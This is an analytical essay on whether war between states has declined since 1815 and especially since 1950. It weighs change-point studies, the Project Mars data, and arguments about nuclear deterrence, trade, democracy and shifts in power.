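So Braumoeller found no decline over the two centuries, and if anything a gradual rise until the Cold War ended. Williams repeated the analysis with newer data up to 2014, this time including threats and shows of force. The years 1820–49 were again calmer than the next thirty. But the rate of conflict drifted down to roughly its usual level during the Cold War instead of dropping suddenly at the end, so the sharp fall around 1990 may depend on which conflicts one counts.

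Clauset objects to dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states, because the number of pairs has grown so fast that the rate would fall even if the world had the same number of wars every year. This makes Braumoeller's result more striking, because he found no long decline even with a measure biased towards showing one. He also added up wars between states, colonial wars and wars between non-state groups, without dividing by anything, and found no change in 200 years.

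There is other evidence that states started fewer wars after the Cold War. Reviewing Braumoeller's book in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Reiter (2020) observed that there had been no interstate war since 2003, except arguably the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. If new wars began at Clauset's rate of one every 1.91 years, the chance of a seventeen-year gap anywhere in two centuries would be only about 1%. This points to a real fall in the number of wars, which Clauset's simulations could not have detected because they keep the dates fixed and stop in 2003.

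The gap ended two months after Reiter's review, when Azerbaijan and Armenia went to war. The gap may also be partly due to how researchers count wars. Reiter and two colleagues found several wars since 1945 that were missing from the Correlates of War data, including fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s and between Indonesia and Malaysia in the 1960s.

Braumoeller's other main question was whether wars have become less likely to grow. He compared how quickly wars become rarer with size in different periods, much as Cederman and colleagues did for the years around 1789. He found no change since 1815, whether he used total battle deaths, deaths relative to the populations at war or deaths relative to world population. (Final death tolls measure escalation only indirectly.)

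He told 80,000 Hours that the slopes for different periods were so close that even ten times as many wars would not reveal a difference. I doubt that, because two slopes estimated from so few wars can match by chance. Clauset's exponent of 1.53, estimated from 51 wars, has a margin of error of 0.07. If those wars were split into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between their exponents would be at least 0.15. If the true exponent had risen to 1.83 in the later group, the test would have had at most an even chance of detecting it. Yet that rise would have made wars with more than 7 million battle deaths about an eighth as common among wars above Clauset's threshold.

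If nothing has changed, an extremely deadly war remains a serious risk. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), a summary from Braumoeller's university, gives his estimate that a century with fifty wars has a 13% chance of one whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population, which was at least 70 million people in 2019. The summary's headline credits "random luck" with preventing another world war, which goes further than the research does. Braumoeller thought that international orders, such as the Western alliance since 1945, keep the peace among their members, though they may make war with outsiders more likely.

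### Do wars really begin at random?

The 20% figure assumes that a quiet year leaves the next year's risk unchanged. A 2023 preprint on repeated disputes, by Okamoto and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt this for particular pairs of states. They tested seven pairs separately, including US–China and US–Russia. A power law was plausible for all seven, but a Poisson process failed for three, including both American pairs.

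Under a power law, the longer a calm has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. With the exponent of 1.51 estimated for China and the United States, a calm has about a 70% chance of doubling in length, whether it has lasted two years or ten, as long as it stays within the range the data cover. Under a Poisson process, the length of the calm so far doesn't affect how much longer it will probably last. If great-power wars followed the same power law as these disputes, a long peace would be a reason to expect more peace.

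That condition is very uncertain, because most of the disputes were far short of war and the estimate for China and the United States uses only 29 gaps between disputes. When Okamoto and colleagues looked at conflicts worldwide, regardless of which states were involved, the timing within each of five eras fitted a Poisson process better, as Richardson had found for wars. The power-law exponent for pairs of states was also higher after 1945 than before, which means that disputes tended to recur sooner, although disputes missing from the older records could explain this.

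The power law fits 1900–38 but not 1900–46, apparently because so many pairs of states started fighting at nearly the same times in the two world wars. Alliances linked these states' decisions, so a model that treats each pair separately works least well for the largest wars.

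## What is the evidence that war declined after 1950?

Wars between organised armies have started less often since 1950. The fullest data set records 49 such wars in 1951–2011, compared with about 82 expected at the earlier rate. Several studies also find that wars became smaller at some point between 1945 and 1965, but they disagree about the date, and the evidence is weaker than for the drop in frequency. There is little sign of a decline in very large wars, which matter most for great-power conflict, but the record is too short to rule one out.

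Clauset found that an unchanging process could have produced the calm since 1940. The later studies look directly for a change in that process or use a wider set of wars.

### How a change-point test works

A change point is a date at which the statistical process that produces the data appears to change. To look for one, a researcher lists the wars in order of starting date and takes three steps.

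1. Divide the list at some date and fit a separate curve of war sizes to each part.
2. Give each part a cost, which is higher the worse its curve fits. A common choice is −2 times the logarithm of the probability of the data under that curve.
3. Add up the costs and a penalty for every part, then repeat this for other ways of dividing the list. The best division has the lowest total.

In symbols, where β is the penalty,

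**total = sum of the costs + β × number of parts**

The penalty is necessary because two curves always fit at least as well as one. Without it, the test would keep adding breaks until it was fitting curves to individual wars.

The Norwegian statistician Nils Lid Hjort ran a test of this kind in 2018, in a post for the University of Oslo. He looked for a single change in the distribution of war sizes among the 51 interstate wars above Clauset's threshold of 7,061 battle deaths, and the best date was February 1965, early in the Vietnam War. The power-law exponent was 1.45 for the 37 earlier wars and 1.93 for the 14 later ones. With those exponents, about one in nine of the earlier wars would reach a million deaths, compared with one in a hundred of the later ones.

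Whether this break is justified depends on the penalty for making the model more complex. Dividing the wars at 1965 improves the fit by 4.7 points but adds two parameters, a date and a second exponent. The lenient Akaike information criterion has a penalty of 2 points per parameter, or 4 in total, so the break is justified. Under the stricter Bayesian information criterion, the penalty per parameter is the natural logarithm of the number of wars. The total is 2 × ln 51, or 7.9, so the break is not justified.

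Hjort gives a p-value of 0.007 for the difference between the two groups. That calculation treats 1965 as a date fixed in advance, but he chose it because the contrast is greatest there. Even for a fixed date, the p-value looks too low, since the standard test on his two averages gives about 0.02. His more general tests gave weaker evidence. One did not reject an unchanging process, and another, designed to detect a single break, gave a p-value of 0.06. His colleague Céline Cunen says in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* that 1965 is the clearest break in the data but not "bomb-proof".

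### Did wars between states become smaller in 1950?

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled all 95 interstate wars in the Correlates of War data instead of only the 51 largest. This moved the most likely date for the decline from 1965 to 1950, when the Korean War started.

Their method also shows how uncertain the date is. For each candidate year, they measure how much better the best-fitting year matches the real record than the candidate does. They then simulate many records with a true break in the candidate year and measure the same gap in each. They reject the candidate if the real gap is larger than nearly all the simulated ones. Many years pass this test, and in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), Cunen and Hjort name 1939 and 1965 as likely candidates too. They also try to narrow the range by tracking how often anti-war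 words appear in books over time, an idea from Pinker. This works only if attitudes in print and deaths in battle changed at the same moment, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

*Wars and Whales* (Cunen, 2018) points out a more basic limitation. The method assumes exactly one abrupt break, so it will produce a date even if nothing changed, and it can't represent a gradual decline or a series of ups and downs. Checking whether the break is real requires measuring how much the wars before it differ from the wars after it.

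Hjort (2023), in *War, Peace .. and the Long Peace*, extended the data to 97 wars and compared the median and upper quartile of war sizes before and after the break. The upper quartile, the size that a quarter of wars exceed, fell significantly (p = 0.022), but the median did not. So there is moderate evidence that the larger interstate wars shrank, but no clear evidence that the typical one did.

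### How many breaks are there?

In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (2020), Fagan, Knight and colleagues allowed any number of breaks and set no dates for them in advance. They also included civil and colonial wars. They used two data sets, the full Correlates of War collection and a revised list by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch.

Fagan and colleagues first tested existing methods on artificial war data, where they knew the right answer. Most did badly, and some found more than fifty breaks where there was one. Even the two best penalties often found breaks in data that had none. One found three or more in about 64% of trials, and the other found at least one in about 45%. The researchers therefore put most trust in breaks that both penalties find.

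Four periods stand out across their analyses. The directions below refer to the sizes of wars, because the method ignores how often wars start.

| Break | What followed | Likely background |
|---|---|---|
| 1830s to 1840s | Probably more killing | The great powers' cooperation after Napoleon broke down |
| Around 1910 | Much more killing | The era of the world wars |
| Around 1950 | Less killing | The end of that era |
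| Around 1994 | Less killing | The end of the Cold War |

The evidence is stronger for some of the four breaks than for others. In the Correlates of War data, without adjustment for population, the test finds only two breaks, one shortly before the First World War and one shortly after the Second. The evidence for the 1994 break is strongest in Gleditsch's data, once the figures are divided by world population. The test found no credible break among wars in which no state took part, which is reassuring because it shows that the test does not find breaks in all data.

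The headline of the University of York's *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020) overstates the research. Fagan and colleagues write that they are not trying to prove or disprove any thesis, and they leave out gradual change.

*Pi-Change* (2026) reports similar results from a newer algorithm, but the algorithm's designers specified 1914 and 1939 in advance as likely dates of change, so the results are weak evidence about when war changed. Fagan and colleagues had avoided specifying likely dates because they worried that doing so would lead them to find what they expected.

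A rise around 1910 and a fall around 1950 could also mean that the world wars were an aberration and that war then returned to normal. Distinguishing this from a real improvement requires comparing the years since 1950 with the nineteenth century, the period for which the Correlates of War data are worst.

### Why Project Mars gives a different nineteenth century

In the Correlates of War list of interstate wars, new wars started half as often in the nineteenth century as later, but in Project Mars they started nearly twice as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950. Spagat and colleagues prefer Project Mars mainly because it does not require belligerents to be recognised states. It therefore includes colonial wars and the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars, which the Correlates of War Project keeps on a separate list. Of the twenty deadliest wars in Project Mars that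 are missing from the interstate list, ten date from the nineteenth century and three from after 1950.

The interstate list also omits nine wars between 1816, when it nominally starts, and 1823, including the Greek War of Independence. Some of its death tolls are inaccurate too. It overstates deaths in the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88 at least twofold, which makes that war the third-largest of all.

These are good reasons to prefer Mars for counting wars, but many of the wars it adds were part of colonial expansion. European governments could have stopped fighting those without becoming any less willing to fight each other. Some of the decline could also be a shift towards guerrilla war, which Mars leaves out. Spagat and colleagues accept that their result applies only to conventional war, though they know of no purely unconventional war deadly enough to rank among the ten largest.

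### Fewer wars since 1950

The Project Mars dataset lists 203 wars from 1800 to 1950, or 1.34 a year. At that rate, we would expect about 82 wars in the 61 years from 1951 to 2011, but the dataset lists 49. If wars started at random at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing 49 or fewer in that period would be below one in ten thousand.

The table repeats the sum with other baselines and adds the wars in which more than 100,000 soldiers died in action.

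| Baseline | Wars of any size expected in 1951–2011 | Wars above 100,000 expected in 1951–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1950 | 82 | 4.0 |
| 1800–99 only | 92 | 1.8 |
| 1900–50 only | 63 | 8.4 |
| *Actual number* | *49* | *4* |

Much of the decline in the total comes from the nineteenth century. Comparing the rate after 1950 with the rate for 1900–50 alone gives a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

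Spagat and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which estimates how probable a decline is rather than how surprising the data would be without one. It starts from a prior, a spread of beliefs about the rate of war after 1950, and updates it with the wars that happened. They centred the main prior on the 1800–1950 rate so that it was neutral about a decline. After the update, there was a 99% probability that the rate was below the old average. With a prior centred on the 1900–50 rate, the probability was 94%.

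They also report a stricter comparison that allows for uncertainty about the starting beliefs. It draws one rate at random from the starting beliefs and one from the updated beliefs. The chance that the updated rate is lower is 91% with the longer baseline and 79% with the shorter one. A fall in the number of wars is therefore likely on any of these assumptions, but a good deal less certain than the first p-value suggests.

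Mars and the Norwegian studies show a change at the same date, but they differ on what changed. Nygård and colleagues found that interstate wars became smaller. In Mars, wars became less frequent, but their median death toll was higher after 1950 than before. Both results can be true because the data sets cover different wars, but together they don't show that war became both rarer and smaller.

### Is 1950 the right dividing line?

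Spagat and colleagues took 1950 from earlier studies that had searched for the best date, and Fagan worked on one of those studies too. Testing for a change at a date already picked for its contrast tends to exaggerate the change. Choosing 1950 also puts the Korean War, the only sizable great-power war since 1945, in the violent earlier period.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1980 that the Korean War shaped the Cold War more than any earlier event did. High American defence budgets, large armies in Europe and commitments to resist communism everywhere all came after it. But the war also made both sides more careful about trying to change borders by force, because each had tried to conquer the other half of Korea and failed at a terrible cost. Governments also learned that they could limit a war. The American general Matthew Ridgway said that before Korea, the concept of limited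 warfare "never entered our councils".

This makes 1950 a reasonable choice, though there is an equally good case for 1945, when the atomic bomb arrived. Spagat and colleagues also credit the end of most colonial wars, United Nations peacekeeping, greater restraint towards civilians and the end of the Cold War, but these worked gradually, so they can't explain a sudden break.

### Deaths, or deaths per head?

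The evidence for a decline looks much stronger if one divides battle deaths by world population, which grew almost fivefold between 1850 and 2000.

Pinker prefers to use the rate, as researchers usually do when they compare murder. In 2018, India had over twelve times as many homicides as El Salvador, but its homicide rate was less than a sixteenth of El Salvador's. Few people would call India the more dangerous country.

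In a 2011 review of Pinker's book, the psychologist Robert Epstein objected that a fall in the share of the population killed is little comfort if the number killed stays high or rises. Cirillo and Taleb make the same objection, although they themselves scaled past death tolls up to today's population. Clauset's tests used absolute numbers of deaths.

The rate of war deaths per person in the world is the right measure of personal risk, but it is a doubtful test of whether states behave differently. Population growth in Brazil lowers the rate without changing how many soldiers die in a war between Iran and Iraq. If wars had stayed the same size for two centuries, the rate would still have fallen steeply because world population grew.

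On the other hand, more people might well mean more or larger wars if nothing else changed. In Richardson's model, the number of wars grows with world population to the power 0.57, so doubling the population would lead to about 48% more wars. He found a slight fall instead, and called it "a suggestion, but not a conclusive proof" that humanity had become less warlike. Nobody knows the correct exponent, so neither absolute deaths nor deaths per head is a neutral test of whether war has declined.

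Dividing by population can also create or hide breaks in the data. Fagan and colleagues think a sharp change in population growth in the 1950s probably produced one of the post-war breaks in their adjusted data. They recommend analysing the raw and adjusted data separately and comparing the results.

Clauset's similar objection to dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states is stronger, because the number of pairs has grown much faster than the population. Among the great powers, though, the number of pairs fell from 28 in 1910 to 10 in the Cold War, and three of those 10 were between allies: the United States, Britain and France. The long peace may therefore partly reflect how few pairs of rivals were left.

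### Has better medicine hidden some wars?

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that battle deaths exaggerate the decline of war because wounded soldiers now survive more often. The Correlates of War data include only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A war in which 6,000 soldiers are hit would be included if one in three of them died (2,000 deaths) but left out if one in ten died (600 deaths), even though the fighting was just as heavy.

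Spagat and colleagues agree that better medicine and organisation have reduced war deaths, at least in rich countries, but they see this as part of the explanation for the decline, not evidence against it. Deaths in childbirth have also fallen largely for these reasons, and nobody calls that fall an illusion. They add that counting soldiers' deaths from disease would make the decline in war deaths look larger.

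They are right about the human toll of war. But Fazal's point still holds if the question is how readily governments fight, because a government that sends soldiers into battle has chosen war whether or not its surgeons can save them. Her point matters most for small wars near the threshold for inclusion, which provide much of the evidence that wars have become less frequent.

Medicine is still unlikely to explain the whole decline. The median war in Mars had 4,178 deaths, and the threshold for inclusion is 500. If war sizes follow a power law between those two figures, deaths in every war would have to fall almost fivefold to push 40% of wars below the threshold and so match the rough size of the decline after 1950. Few armies can have improved their medical care that much, and many of the wars since 1950 took place in poor countries.

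### The largest wars

The evidence for a decline weakens as the wars get larger. The earlier rate predicts about 40 wars above the median size in Mars for 1951–2011, and there were 28 (p slightly above 0.03). Spagat and colleagues find no good evidence of a decline among the largest quarter of wars. In the Bayesian analysis, the results for wars with more than roughly 30,000 killed in action are ambiguous and sometimes point against a decline.

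The 1800–1950 rate predicts 4.0 wars with more than 100,000 deaths after 1950, and four occurred. That is less than half the number predicted by the 1900–50 rate and more than twice the number predicted by the nineteenth-century rate. Moving the Korean War into the later period raises the actual number to five and lowers the 1800–1950 prediction to 3.7. Whether wars of this size became less frequent therefore depends almost entirely on whether the first half of the twentieth century is considered normal.

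Dividing by world population makes the result stronger. The fall is significant for every minimum size up to about 2.7 deaths per 100,000 people, equivalent today to a war with about 200,000 killed in action. With a looser standard, that range extends to about 800,000 killed. These results suggest that an average person's risk from large wars has fallen, but they depend on the choice of denominator for the reasons above.

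Spagat and colleagues also calculated how often their test would detect a real decline. They took an earlier rate of war, reduced it by a fixed share, and worked out how likely the next 61 years were to show significantly fewer wars. At the rate for wars above the median size, the test would miss a 30% decline more than half the time. It would usually miss a decline of 10% or 20% even when applied to wars of every size at the high nineteenth-century rate.

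The same procedure can hardly detect a decline in wars with more than 100,000 deaths. The decline would be statistically significant only if no such wars occurred in the 61 years, and the chance of that would be just 13% even if their true rate had halved in 1950. The lack of evidence for a decline is therefore a poor reason to believe either that the danger has stayed the same or that it has fallen.

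Spagat and colleagues asked how many wars between 2012 and 2031 would undo their findings. They consider it very unlikely that enough wars will occur to undo their result for wars of all sizes. For the largest quarter of wars, a decline would become statistically significant by 2031 only if there were at most three such wars in that period. There were five in the previous twenty years, all before 1998. When Spagat and colleagues wrote in March 2023, the war in Ukraine was almost certainly already in the largest quarter.

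Even if this test supported a decline, it would provide little evidence about a war on the scale of 1914 or 1939, because only 14 of the roughly 63 wars in the largest quarter killed more than 100,000 soldiers.

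## Do wealth and nuclear weapons make great powers less willing to fight?

Wealth and nuclear weapons probably make great powers less willing to fight, though neither makes a great-power war impossible. Nuclear weapons increase the damage a government would expect from such a war, and growth reduces what it could hope to gain from conquest. But deterrence gives little protection against accidents, and when one power grows faster than another, the slower one may see a reason to fight before it falls further behind.

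Statistics on the years since 1945 do little to separate these causes, because they appeared at almost the same time. The atomic bomb and the United Nations both date from 1945. According to 80,000 Hours, world exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, and the share of countries that are democracies rose from under 10% in 1945 to about half. Older cases help more, especially 1914, when the great powers traded heavily and had no nuclear weapons.

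### Nuclear deterrence

A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Suppose an attacker destroys 95% of an enemy's 200 missiles. Ten survive, and if each can reach a different city, the attacker could lose ten cities in a war it has otherwise won. Governments could once protect their people by defeating the enemy's army, but that doesn't work against an enemy with missile submarines hidden at sea.

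The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter even an attacker who doubts it would be carried out. A government that has already lost its cities gains little by retaliating, so an attacker may suspect that it wouldn't. But if the harm from retaliation would be 1,000 times the value of the prize, the attacker's expected loss exceeds the gain unless the chance of retaliation is below one in a thousand.

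Mutual deterrence can't explain all of the long peace, because the United States alone had the bomb until 1949, and for some years after that Soviet forces had few means of reaching American cities. Chatagnier and Castelli (2016), in *A Modern Peace?*, add that nuclear weapons cannot explain peace among states that have none. That is a good objection when explaining the decline of war in general, but it matters less for peace among the great powers, because all five great powers of the Cold War had tested a nuclear weapon by 1964.

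Deterrence may also make small wars safer to fight. If two governments are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons, each can risk a limited attack. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Both conflicts stayed small, which supports the idea that nuclear states avoid all-out war. But the paradox cannot hold completely if small wars might grow into nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons help prevent small wars only because of that risk, which also makes any small war between nuclear powers dangerous.

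### Were the close calls luck?

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane on a flight to the Arctic strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights hid the stars its pilot was steering by. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the United States responded by sending up F-102 fighters armed with nuclear missiles. The U-2 pilot found his way out before the two groups of fighters met. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy asking whether the flight was a provocation.

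Other incidents began with false alarms in warning systems. In 1979, American screens showed a Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the system. In 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet satellite to signal the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five.

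How much luck avoiding war took depends on the chance that each close call would have led to war, which nobody knows. With ten independent close calls, the chance of at least one war is about 10% if each had a 1% chance of causing one, 40% if each had a 5% chance, and 65% if each had a 10% chance. The close calls therefore make it plausible that luck helped prevent war, but they don't show how much.

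They are also partly evidence for deterrence, since the people involved looked hard for reasons not to fire. But deterrence restrains only leaders who think they can still avoid war, and a leader who believes enemy missiles are already in the air has lost the main reason to hold back. According to 80,000 Hours, technical accidents have become less frequent as warning systems have improved, though tension still makes leaders more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

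### Does conquest still pay?

The best-known argument that wealth makes war pointless is older than nuclear weapons. In *The Great Illusion*, the British journalist Norman Angell (1909) argued that a conqueror can't profit by seizing modern wealth, because it rests on credit and contracts that the seizure would destroy. He argued that a conqueror who respects private property gains nothing either. His example was Germany's annexation of Alsace, after which the Alsatians kept their property and no individual German became richer.

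Angell also pointed to the bond market. Belgian government bonds paying 3% sold at 96 and German ones at 82, so investors accepted a return of about 3.1% from Belgium but wanted 3.7% from Germany. If military power brought prosperity, Angell reasoned, lenders should have preferred the stronger state. The comparison is weak because interest rates also depend on how much a government borrows. Belgium also owed some of its safety to a treaty in which the great powers had guaranteed its neutrality, which Germany broke in 1914.

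Angell had claimed only that war was futile, though many people took the First World War as a refutation of him. Some of his economics did look wrong, however. He had warned of financial chaos on both sides if a German general looted the Bank of England. This never happened, but The Spectator (1933) recalled that bank balances did not vanish when war came, and that Britain seemed as prosperous as ever while it lasted. Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, made the more defensible claim that conquest can bring some gain, but less than the war costs. The Second World War supports this version. Germany extracted about a third of French output a year during the occupation, which came nowhere near paying for the war.

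Gat puts more weight on the benefits of peace than on the losses from war. In his essay for the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, he estimates that wealth per head has grown 30- to 50-fold since the industrial revolution began. When wealth came mostly from land and hardly grew, one ruler could become much richer only by taking from another. An industrial country can become much richer by investing at home, and as long as markets are open it can buy ore without owning the mine.

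Chatagnier and Castelli tested a similar idea on data from 1960 to 2007. States with a larger share of industry in their economies were less likely to enter a dispute that killed anyone, even after allowing for democracy and capitalism. But no great powers fought a large war with each other in those years, so the result comes from other kinds of conflict. Germany was highly industrial when it went to war in 1939. Chatagnier and Castelli attribute that war to outdated ideologies, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought warlike attitudes could outlive the economy that had produced them. They may be right, but allowing this exception makes the theory hard to refute.

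### The capitalist peace

The political scientist Erik Gartzke thinks trade is only part of what makes rich market economies peaceful. In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer argue that financial markets help governments judge each other's threats. A leader who threatens war frightens investors, who move their money abroad. If the leader accepts the loss and repeats the threat, the other side has good reason to believe it and may make concessions instead of fighting. In a closed economy, a leader loses less by making a threat, so the other side has less reason to believe it.

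In *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, Gartzke (2023) argues that development also changes what states fight about. Rich states seldom want more land, because they can buy what it produces and occupying it takes many expensive soldiers. They do use force, often far from home, to change other governments or their policies. In three data sets, conflicts involving more developed states caused fewer battle deaths on both sides, although such states were capable of killing far more people.

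This is much less reassuring about a great-power war than about the average war. Gartzke expects developed states to fight especially bloody wars in the rare cases when the policy at stake is fundamental, and gives the world wars as examples.

The evidence that trade itself prevents war is mixed. Many statistical studies have found that countries that trade more fight less, but countries also avoid trading with likely enemies. When Omar Keshk and two colleagues allowed for both effects in 2004, they found better evidence that conflict reduces trade than that trade reduces conflict. Monteiro and Debs note in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) that if trade gives one side more to lose from fighting, the other may push harder, so the net effect could go either way.

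### Expected trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that governments' willingness to fight depends on how much trade they expect in future. A country that specialises in order to trade becomes richer but more vulnerable to losing that trade. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), Copeland illustrates this with a country whose output is 100 without trade and 110 with it. If its partner then cuts off trade, output falls by 25 to 85, below where it started, because the country has stopped making things it needs.

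Suppose a war would leave this country with an expected 95. It prefers peace while it expects trade to continue, because 110 is more than 95, but it prefers war once it expects trade to be cut off, because 95 is more than 85. The amount of trade today could be the same in both cases.

Copeland's main example is Japan in 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil supply, and Japanese leaders feared that their country would fall behind the oil-rich United States and Soviet Union even if it survived. They tried three rounds of diplomacy, then moved decisively towards war in late November when they saw that President Roosevelt would not relent. Copeland's encouraging example is the Soviet Union of the late 1980s, whose leaders became more conciliatory as they came to hope for more trade with the West.

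Copeland examined forty periods between 1790 and 1991 and counted nearly 87% of them as support for his theory. The political scientist Benjamin Fordham objects that Copeland chose periods that contained or led up to crises and wars. This leaves out calm relationships, such as that between Britain and the United States after 1896, in which trade may have done the most to keep the peace. Gartzke doubts that the theory is new, because the cost of losing trade always lies in the future. Both objections seem right, but heavy trade still offers little reassurance if either government expects an embargo.

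### Did trade fail in 1914?

The First World War is the obvious case against the idea that commerce prevents war. Britain, France and Germany were among one another's main trading partners, yet Britain and France fought Germany for over four years.

*Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu 2012) argues that World War I began in the part of Europe that traded least. The western powers had settled several dangerous crises peacefully, including two over Morocco, while crises in the less integrated east often led to fighting. Germany then strengthened its commitment to Austria-Hungary, and Russia did the same with Serbia. Austria-Hungary and Serbia had little trade to lose, and these commitments gave them more power to decide whether Germany and Russia went to war.

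East and west did differ, but trade may not be the cause. The Ottoman Empire was losing its European lands, and rival nationalists had far more territory to fight over in the Balkans than anywhere in western Europe. Germany's leaders also promised Austria-Hungary support in early July, when they could have urged restraint, so their ally did not simply drag them into the war.

Gat puts more weight on protectionism. As governments raised tariffs and divided up colonies, they came to fear that they could buy raw materials and sell their goods only in territory they controlled. This explanation fits the 1930s better than 1914, when international trade was near a record high. Copeland's theory is compatible with high trade, because German leaders could still fear losing access later, but that fear is hard to separate from their fear of the Russian army. In Mulligan's less tidy account, *The Fraying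 Bonds of Peace*, leaders who did not want a general war kept using arms build-ups, colonial wars and ultimatums until commerce had become part of the military rivalry.

Angell's argument that war does not pay is the easiest to reconcile with the First World War, which left even most of the victors poorer. But this can deter governments only if they recognise it in advance. Nuclear weapons may help them do so, because few people can imagine a short nuclear war that ends in celebration. Joseph Nye and other scholars at Harvard suggested in 1983 that the leaders of 1914 would have stopped if a crystal ball had shown them Europe in 1918, and that nuclear weapons act as that crystal ball.

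One war between countries that trade very heavily shows that such trade is not enough to prevent war, but it doesn't show that trade has no effect.

### Democracy and the discrediting of war

Democracies have almost never fought wars against each other, a pattern called the democratic peace. Voters who would bear the burden of a war can remove a leader, parliaments can block a war, and governments that settle disputes by law at home may expect other democracies to do the same. But several studies that Gartzke reviews find the pattern only among wealthy democracies, so wealth may partly explain it. Chatagnier and Castelli also point out that Latin America and East Asia had long periods of peace when many of their governments were not democratic.

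Whether the First World War is an exception depends on how democracy is defined. In 1914, a larger share of men could vote for the German parliament than for the British one, but the German government answered to the emperor. If the definition puts more weight on elections, the war is at least a partial exception.

Even if democracies never fought each other, many of today's great powers could still go to war. The Correlates of War list has seven great powers, which form 21 pairs. Ten of those pairs consist of two democracies, and the other eleven include China, Russia or both. The democracies are also linked by alliances with the United States, so the peace among them is weak evidence that democracy in particular prevents war.

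The political scientist John Mueller offers the broader explanation that war between developed countries has gone out of fashion, much as duelling and slavery did. In his view, trade, democracy and international institutions are mainly results of this change, and American military power had little to do with it. An obvious objection is that the Second World War began after the First had turned much of European opinion against war. Mueller answers that hardly anyone in Europe except Hitler wanted the second one. If so, one leader can still start a major war that nearly everyone else opposes. Chatagnier and Castelli also object that the argument doesn't explain where the new attitudes came from.

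### International orders

In *International Order and Armed Conflict*, Braumoeller defines an international order as a set of laws and practices that powerful states accept in exchange for security. The Concert of Europe kept the great powers largely at peace between Napoleon's defeat and the Crimean War, although RAND notes that sceptics regard it as little more than high-minded rhetoric. The Western order has kept the peace among its members since 1945.

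The same principles can give members reasons to fight outsiders. Western ideas of human rights helped unite Western states, but they also led to a doctrine that justifies armed intervention in other countries. Two orders with incompatible principles can also threaten each other, as Braumoeller argued the Western and communist orders did during the Cold War (*Only the Dead*, 2019).

It is also unclear how much orders cause the peace inside them. NATO may have restrained its members, or it may have admitted mostly states unlikely to fight one another anyway. France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years before 1945, so they were not naturally peaceful neighbours. But they also became rich democracies with a common enemy, so the causes are again hard to separate.

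Levy and Thompson argue that strong states and commerce should not get too much credit for peace, because both also supplied the soldiers, taxes and loans for larger wars. The wealth that makes a government reluctant to start a war can help it keep fighting once one has begun.

### How uneven growth can cause a war

Growth also changes the balance of power between states. Suppose one economy has an output of 100 and grows by 2% a year, while its rival starts at 60 and grows by 5%. After eighteen years the first has reached 143 and the second 144. Both are much richer, but the first has lost its lead. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski developed power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely around this point, when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state.

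A shift in power need not cause a war, since both sides could avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing to the division that a war would probably produce. But the rising state cannot credibly promise to respect today's bargain once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. A war would settle the dispute for good but do 10 worth of damage to each state. The value of fighting for each state is therefore 100 times its chance of winning, minus 10.

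| | Today | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state's chance of winning | 70% | 40% |
| Value of fighting to the declining state | 60 | 30 |
| Value of fighting to the rising state | 20 | 50 |
| Declining state's share in deals that both prefer to war | 60–80 | 30–50 |

If a deal made today were permanent, the two states could agree on a 70–30 split, which would give each of them 10 more than war. But in ten years the rising state will be able to get 50 by fighting, so it will no longer accept 30. The declining state can then expect at most 50, while fighting today is worth 60. It therefore prefers to fight now, even though a lasting 70–30 deal would leave both sides better off.

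In this example, the declining state's prospects fall by 30, which is more than the two sides' combined war costs of 20. If each side's cost were 20 instead of 10, fighting today would be worth 50 to the declining state and a later deal could give it up to 60, so peace would be possible. If each side's cost were 80, fighting today would be worth −10, and the declining state would be better off handing over the whole prize than fighting. Very destructive weapons can therefore remove the motive for an early war if the declining state believes it would suffer the damage.

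The example leaves out the benefits the declining state would enjoy over the ten years, which are a reason to wait. It also assumes that leaders can predict the shift and that victory would stop it, but governments often get both wrong.

German generals reasoned this way in 1914. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, expected Russia to finish rearming within two or three years and thought Germany's chances in a war would only get worse. But many declining powers have not attacked. Britain let the United States overtake it, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, although it knew its nuclear monopoly would end. Uneven growth seems dangerous mainly when the two sides already expect to be enemies and the declining side finds the prospect of being weaker intolerable. A sudden technical lead, perhaps in AI, could shift power faster than growth does.

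### Why "less likely but worse" may not be safer

As 80,000 Hours notes, technology may have made great-power war less likely but deadlier, so its effect on expected harm is unclear. Much depends on the risk of unintended war, because fear of the consequences does less to prevent it.

Suppose a deliberate great-power war has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause 100 units of harm. New weapons then make any war ten times as harmful but deter every deliberate one. The risk of an accidental war stays the same.

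| Yearly risk of accidental war | Expected yearly harm before | Expected yearly harm after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
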